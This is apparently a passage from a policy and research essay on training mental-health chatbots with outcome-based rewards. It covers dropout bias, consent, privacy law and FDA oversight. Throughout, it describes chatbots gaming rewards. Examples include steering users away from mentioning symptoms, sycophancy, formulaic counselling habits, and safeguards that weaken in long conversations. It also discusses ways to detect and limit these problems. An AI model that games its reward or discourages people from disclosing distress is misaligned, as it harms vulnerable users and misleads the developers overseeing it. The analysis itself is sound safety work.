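**Symptoms.** If a classifier infers symptoms from the conversation, a chatbot can improve its score by changing the subject when the mother mentions that she isn't sleeping. A questionnaire is harder to influence, but a chatbot that keeps calling her exhaustion a busy spell might lead her to under-report it. Nobody appears to have observed this in a mental-health chatbot. The closest example is the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which the chatbot steered users away from a request that would have exposed a failure. Steering people away from discussing symptoms would be especially harmful because it could stop them from seeking treatment.

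**Follow-through.** Rewarding a chatbot when people follow its advice can favour easy steps over more helpful ones. Suppose 90% of people follow the advice to take three deep breaths, which lowers their depression score by 0.1 points, while 40% follow the advice to have a difficult conversation, which lowers it by 2 points. The average benefit per person advised is 0.09 points for the breathing and 0.8 points for the conversation, but the breathing advice would earn more than twice the reward. The developer could give more credit for harder steps, though the chatbot might then push people into steps they aren't ready for.

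**Relationships.** Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship, so a developer might reward apologies or reconciliation. That would often help in an ordinary quarrel, but the reward would be just as high when a frightened wife apologised to a controlling husband. The chatbot could learn to recommend apologising in both cases, especially if few users in the training data described abuse openly.

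**Clinical style.** The clearest observed case comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from the digital-health company Sword Health, trained a chatbot to write counselling replies, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. They also tested the chatbot on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated support conversations that was not used in the reward.

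The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Scores fell most for how natural and unrepetitive the replies were. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%, and many replies ended by offering the user two options. Repeating these habits in every reply makes for poor counselling, although neither is bad in a single reply and a psychologist comparing two replies might reasonably prefer the one with a clear question.

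Such formulas can be popular. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that one template, which opens mainly by paraphrasing and validating what the person said, matched 60 to 83% of replies from three recent models but about 6% of replies written by people. Preference training may not have created the template, but rating replies one at a time would do little to discourage it, because each rater sees it only once.

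### When unhappy users stop answering

Dropout can distort a reward as well as a trial. Suppose 100 users rate their well-being from 0 to 10. Sixty give 7 and forty give 3, so the average is

(60 × 7 + 40 × 3) / 100 = 5.4

After an update, half of the unhappy users stop answering. Everyone else gives the same rating as before:

(60 × 7 + 20 × 3) / 80 = 6.0

The average has risen by 0.6 points although nobody is better off, and the twenty who left may be worse off. A developer who used this average only to evaluate the chatbot would be misled once. If the developer rewarded the chatbot for raising the average, training would also reinforce whatever had driven those users away, such as brusque replies to people who complain.

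Reporting the response rate would reveal the problem here, because it fell from 100% to 80%. A developer could also calculate the range of possible averages. If all twenty missing users would have given 0, the true average is 4.8, and if they would all have given 10, it is 6.8. That range includes the original 5.4, so the developer can't claim an improvement. But when only 30% of users answer, the range covers 7 points of a 10-point scale, which is too wide to be much use.

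Counting every missing answer as zero would remove the incentive to lose unhappy users, but it would reward the chatbot for pestering people to reply. A better check is to pick some of the non-responders at random and try much harder to reach them, perhaps through a person instead of the app. If ten of the twenty answer and their scores average 3, the developer has good reason to think the rise wasn't real. Some people will still refuse, as is their right.

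### Is ordinary preference training any safer?

Supporters of outcome training can reply, as Anderson and colleagues do, that developers already train on worse signals, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The GPT-4o update supports this argument, as does the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, which traces sycophancy to raters' preference for agreement. If a company rejects depression scores because a chatbot might game them but keeps training on thumbs ratings, it is keeping the measure with stronger evidence of gaming.

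Still, a measure closer to what matters may be no safer as a reward. A reader can find flattery in a transcript, but if a chatbot learned to discourage people from mentioning symptoms, the transcripts would look healthier and the questionnaires might too. Training would then damage the evidence the developer needed to discover the harm. Rewards that cover weeks could also encourage influence that takes weeks to work. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve, though their own attempts with up to ten steps were unstable and produced no clear increase in harm.

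It is therefore safer to use depression scores to overrule satisfaction ratings than to use them as the main reward. For example, a developer could refuse to release a version that people like but that leaves them more depressed. Using the scores to choose among four finished versions puts far less optimization pressure on them than adjusting the chatbot thousands of times to improve them.

### Safety limits that no score can outweigh

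A developer can forbid some replies, such as instructions for self-harm, whatever reward it trains the model on. This ban works only as well as the system that recognises such replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but eventually give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also found that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block a reply.

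Training can magnify such misses. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95. The remaining five are 0.6% of the replies that pass. But if training reinforces only the sixteenth of those replies that users like most, and all five are in that group, they make up about 9% of what the chatbot learns from. The filter therefore needs retesting as the chatbot changes, preferably by clinicians who look for harmful replies it missed.

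Penalties can deal with less serious faults. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. But their theory concerns messages in which the user is wrong, and a chatbot that has heard only the mother's account can't tell whether she is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties, which worked in some training runs but not others.

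Baldo and colleagues updated the penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of replies, identified bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage and wrote a penalty for them. The final MindEval score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without the penalties. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the discovered habits worked less well, because the chatbot mostly developed different habits that the retrained model still rewarded. The evolving penalties can only target a habit after it has appeared in several replies, so they would probably catch "Okay" long before they caught a tendency to avoid the subject of suicide.

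Some researchers combine several rewards so that no single one is easy to exploit. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) does this because a model can satisfy one reward's rules with clinically meaningless text. Combining rewards makes exploitation harder but doesn't prevent it. Meta's chatbot still learned its unwanted goodbyes even though two other reward models also scored its replies.

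### Measures kept out of training

Baldo and colleagues could see the decline only because they had kept MindEval out of the reward. An independent judge can help in the same way. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to get higher scores from a small AI judge with long replies, needless reaffirmation and unnecessary questions. These habits worked less well on a stronger judge that the researchers had not used for training.

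A withheld test must also measure the right fault. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the changes that Zhang and colleagues found, because they measure factual agreement and warmth rather than whether a model sides with someone who is in the wrong. The researchers recommend testing responses to people who are at fault separately from responses to people who aren't, and including explicit requests for honesty. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have seldom checked whether reward models for counselling capture the long-term goals of therapy.

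### The worst-off users as well as the average

Suppose an update lowers the depression scores of 98 users by 1 point and raises those of two others by 10. The average improves by 0.78 points, although two people got much worse. Reporting the number of such people alongside the average is important if a chatbot can learn to harm only a susceptible few.

The developer should compare that number with the control group's, and choose vulnerable groups in advance, such as people who began with severe symptoms or few friends.

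Rare harm is hard to detect even with a control group. About 6,700 people in each group would have to complete a trial for it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deterioration from 4% to 5%. The report should also give response rates for each vulnerable group.

### A fresh trial after retraining

Anderson and colleagues want companies to repeat well-being tests after every major update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, so a month-long trial of each would have been feasible, though it would have delayed their release. The April 2025 update took two days to reach everyone. A company could instead release an update to a random tenth of consenting users. A month later, it could survey them and a similar group still using the old version before releasing the update to everyone else. It would still need to watch for urgent harm from the first day and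 be able to restore the old version quickly.

Trial results can also become less reliable when a company uses them to choose between many versions. If it tests 20 versions and releases the one with the best depression scores, it has selected partly for luck and for any faults in the questionnaire. A second trial of the winning version with new participants would correct for the luck. To check for the faults, the company would need a different measure, such as interviews by clinicians who don't know which version each person used.

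## What consent, privacy and oversight would such training need?

When the mother asks a chatbot about the row with her son, she agrees to get an answer. Training the chatbot on how she does afterwards requires three more permissions, and companies often combine all four in one set of terms.

| Permission | What the mother agrees to | What she may not expect | Can she take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
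| Conversation | The chatbot reads her message and replies | The company may keep the transcript | Yes, by stopping |
| Follow-up | The company asks her in a month how she is | Somebody else may see the notification on her phone | Yes, by opting out |
| Analysis | Researchers link her answers to her conversations | The linked record reveals more than either part | Mostly, until they finish the analysis |
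| Training | Her data changes how the chatbot answers everybody | The model may keep traces of what she wrote | Only in part |

She could reasonably accept the first three and refuse the fourth. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is presumed invalid if people can't agree to different uses of their data separately where that would be appropriate. A company also usually needs explicit consent to use health information, though there are exceptions for healthcare and scientific research.

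### Consent given in distress

Someone who needs help now will find it hard to weigh that help against a distant risk to her privacy. If the mother has to tick a consent box to get an answer, she will probably tick it. She may also fear that refusing will get her worse help, or assume that a chatbot that sounds like a therapist has the same duty of confidentiality. A Colorado law passed in 2026 bars chatbots from implying that health-privacy law protects what users type, according to its sponsors' statement on EIN Presswire, *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*.

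A developer should therefore ask for her consent when she sets up her account or a few days after the row, and give her the same help if she refuses. This makes consent more meaningful but the data less representative. Suppose 20% of users are severely distressed. If 10% of them and 40% of the others agree to follow-up, severely distressed people make up only about 6% of the sample. Researchers can give these people's answers more weight, but that corrects the result only if the severely distressed people who agreed resemble those who refused.

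Asking people to opt in doesn't guarantee a free choice either. Anderson and colleagues point out that defaults, labels and the way a screen presents the choice can steer people, and they call for audits of those too.

### Relatives who never agreed

The mother's message may include her son's name, what he shouted and the fact that he sees a counsellor. Her consent doesn't cover him. The GDPR exempts what people do with information in their private lives, so the exemption applies to her typing the message but not to a company training on it.

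Asking the son for permission would reveal that his mother had discussed him with a chatbot. If a woman has described a controlling husband, contacting him could put her in danger. Keeping relatives' details out of training is usually better. Software can delete names, but a rare illness mentioned alongside a small town may still identify someone. A safer option is to use follow-up answers only to choose between finished versions of the chatbot, so that no text about the son enters the training data.

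### What withdrawal can mean

If the mother changes her mind before training, the company can delete her records. After training, her conversation has slightly altered billions of numbers in the model that other people's conversations also altered, and nobody can isolate its effect. The surest remedy is to retrain without her data, starting from a copy of the model saved before her data was used. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data with less computation, but it is hard to verify that they have removed all of it.

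To prepare for withdrawals, developers could, for example, split 10,000 participants into 20 groups, train a small reward model on each group's data, and average the models' scores. If one person withdraws, the developers need to retrain only the model for that person's group of 500. But any chatbot already trained on the old scores will still reflect them.

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier, properly agreed uses of data unlawful. But if a company collected data unlawfully, a New York law on chatbots and minors that takes effect in January 2027 will let courts order it to delete the data and any models trained on it, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026).

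Erasing all the data of people who withdraw can also hide harm, as dropout can, if the people the chatbot upset are the most likely to withdraw. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects trials of medical products to keep the data that participants gave before they left. An honest consent form would explain that if a participant withdraws, contact will stop at once, her transcript will be left out of future training, answers already counted in a trial will be kept without her name, and her transcript's influence can't be removed from versions already released.

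### When a product test becomes research

The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, usually requires an ethics board's approval and informed consent. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and it applies mainly to research that the federal government funds or carries out. A company that randomises its chatbot's replies only to improve its product can therefore often avoid review, while a university team with a federal grant would need it for the same comparison. The FDA has separate rules for clinical studies of medical devices, whoever funds them.

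The best-known dispute concerns Koko, a peer-support service where people in distress exchange messages with volunteers. In January 2023, its co-founder Robert Morris announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support written with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Volunteers could edit or discard its drafts. Recipients rated these messages higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and response times halved. Koko nonetheless withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty.

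Critics objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without their informed consent. Morris replied that recipients had seen a note about the bot's involvement, and that the test was exempt from the consent rules. He may have been right about the rules, but a reader can't learn from such a note that she is in an experiment or what the company will do with her rating. Of the four permissions, Koko's users had given the one for a conversation, but Koko also analysed the results.

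A later case suggests that ethics review isn't enough by itself. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit debating forum without telling them. One account posed as a trauma counsellor. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public, the researchers said they would not publish the results.

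The risk to the mother is the same whether or not anyone publishes the results. A company should therefore seek independent review whenever it deliberately gives distressed people different replies to see how those people fare, or collects outcome data they wouldn't expect it to collect.

### Health-data and therapy law

America's main health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. It would probably protect what the mother tells her clinic's chatbot, but usually not what she tells a general-purpose assistant. The Federal Trade Commission can still punish a company for breaking its privacy promises. In 2023, it made the online therapy company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing users' data with advertisers. Washington State goes further and requires consent to collect health data beyond what is needed for the service a person asked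 for, which would probably include depression scores collected for training.

State laws on AI therapy mostly regulate who may offer it. The table follows the October overview in National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026), with some dates from Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Illinois (2025), Maine and Vermont (2026), Rhode Island (from January 2027) | Therapy must come from a qualified professional |
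| Nevada (2025) | Companies may not offer AI mental-health chatbots or claim that AI can provide therapy |
| Colorado and Tennessee (2026) | Companies may not present AI as a therapist |
| Utah (2025) | Companies may offer mental-health chatbots that disclose they are AI |

Becker's says the Colorado law bans AI therapy chatbots, but National Law Review, which cites the statute, finds no ban on making them available. California's governor vetoed a ban in September 2026, and the bill's sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

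The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine violators of the state's law after a hearing (DLA Piper, 2025). The law also prohibits therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states, even if they check the results. A therapist there could give the mother a PHQ-9 but probably could not use a classifier to infer her mood from a transcript. Utah bars therapy chatbots from selling or sharing user data, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. That ban could complicate an outside audit unless an exception applies.

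New York's law on minors will limit follow-up. From January 2027, a chatbot may not use what a minor disclosed about their health or personal life in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). It also may not ask about emotions beyond what it needs to answer the user's message. A chatbot that asked a 16-year-old whether last week's panic attacks had stopped would appear to break both rules. El Cronista reports that companies must treat every user as a minor until they confirm the person is an adult, so the mother may have to prove her age before a chatbot can ask how things went with her son.

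Measuring outcomes can change a product's legal position. A company that trains a chatbot to lower depression scores, and advertises that it does, will find it harder to argue that it isn't offering treatment. Existing law may therefore discourage companies that make general assistants from measuring whether those assistants help.

### The FDA's position

The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The discussion therefore centred on products that fewer people use for support than use general assistants.

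No specific rules have followed. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA's page for the paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Hundreds of comments arrived, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). An FDA official has said that the goal is formal guidance (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), published on the website of the app Veisund, counted 1,614 authorised AI devices at the end of September and found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition among them.

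Some patients can nonetheless use such products through the TEMPO pilot. The FDA lets selected companies offer devices before authorisation, and the companies collect data on how patients do. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic has joined the pilot with a service in which a clinician oversees an AI voice agent that delivers CBT by telephone. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices work for these uses.

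The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* lists informed consent and ethics-board review among the requirements that the agency may choose not to enforce. However, *Access Unlocked Part 2*, by the law firm Manatt, explains that care providers must obtain "enhanced consent" and tell patients about the pilot. Patients who agree to treatment in a pilot have not necessarily agreed to help train the next version.

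TEMPO devices are for use in a Medicare programme that ties full payment to results. Mondaq's *CMS And FDA Unveil A Digital Health Pilot For Chronic Conditions* explains that payment depends on the share of an organisation's patients who meet their targets. A chatbot that gets 72 of 100 patients to their targets but makes ten others much worse would score higher on that measure than one that gets 70 there and leaves the rest unchanged. There is no evidence that any company trains on these payments, but a company that did would reward its chatbot for neglecting the patients furthest from their targets.

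### A device that keeps changing

A chatbot that learns from outcomes soon differs from the one that regulators reviewed. It may change even if its maker does nothing, because many products run on another company's model, which that company may update. The FDA is considering options from having manufacturers document changes internally to authorising each change beforehand, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

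One option between these is a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the agreed changes without a new application. The plan has three parts:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes, such as retraining every six months on follow-up answers from adults with mild or moderate depression.
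2. It sets out how it will make and test each change, including the data, the pass marks and what happens if a version fails.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Such plans work best when the manufacturer can predict what will change. Training on outcomes sets a goal but leaves open how the chatbot will reach it, so the chatbot might learn to ask better questions or to discourage people from mentioning symptoms. The plan would therefore need tests for specific faults as well as a target for depression scores.

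It should also compare each new version with the one the FDA reviewed. If a plan allows every update to be up to one point worse on the PHQ-9 than the last, four updates could wipe out a benefit as large as Therabot's 3.7 points, even though each one passed. Keeping the reviewed version for comparison may be impossible if another company supplies the underlying model and retires it.

Testing can't cover everything a generative chatbot might say. The FDA is therefore asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring would then be part of the safety system, so patients who declined it would weaken that system for everyone.

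### Is follow-up surveillance?

Opponents of follow-up can argue that it creates a lasting record of people's worst moments. Hackers could steal it, and a court might order its release in a custody case. A controlling husband might read a message that asks his wife whether she feels safer at home. People who know a company is tracking their mood may also stop telling the chatbot the truth.

But without follow-up, a company sees only the conversation. If the mother stops writing, she may have made peace with her son or become too depressed to type, and the logs would look the same. Someone who deteriorates over several weeks may never send an alarming message. New York already requires some monitoring under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025), reproduced by Public.Law, which says AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

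The surveillance objection is much stronger against training than against evaluation, because evaluation needs far fewer people. With a standard deviation of 5, about 390 respondents per group are enough to detect a one-point difference on the PHQ-9 between two versions of a chatbot. If 30% of people respond, the company must enrol about 2,600. Detecting rare harm takes tens of thousands of people, whereas tracing depression scores to individual replies would take more than a million for a single comparison. A company can therefore look for harm by asking a small sample of volunteers a few questions, without tracking every user.

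### Evaluation first, training later

A developer could put the proposal by Anderson and colleagues for opt-in follow-up into practice in five stages:

1. It recruits volunteers when they aren't in crisis and asks only for permission to follow them up and analyse the results.
2. It compares versions of the chatbot while keeping the answers away from the team that trains them, and publishes response rates as well as scores.
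3. It checks the questionnaire against interviews by clinicians who don't know which version each person used, and tries to reach people who stopped answering. It sets the pass mark beforehand.
4. If the measure passes, it asks participants separately whether it may train on their data. It leaves out those who refuse or don't reply.
5. It trains a trial version, tests it on new volunteers with a measure kept out of training, and releases it only if the results hold up.

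Most of the benefit may come by the end of the third stage, when the developer can already reject versions that leave people worse off. The fourth stage needs the strongest justification because it uses the most sensitive data and is the hardest to undo. If the questionnaire fails in the third stage, the developer should stop there, though it may be reluctant to after spending a good deal of money.

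Several bodies could share the oversight. An ethics board could approve the study and its consent process before the study starts. An independent committee could monitor the results as they arrive and have the power to stop the trial. An outside auditor could compare the consent records with the training data on the company's own systems, to avoid creating a second copy. If the chatbot is a medical device, the FDA could check that each update followed the agreed plan.

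General assistants have no equivalent regulator. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what a well-being mode is optimised for and whether each update makes it more affirming or more withholding, which would at least give auditors something to test. A California law signed in September 2026 could serve as a model. It requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A similar audit could cover training on adults' outcomes. It would be better for a regulator to appoint the auditor and charge the company, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems.
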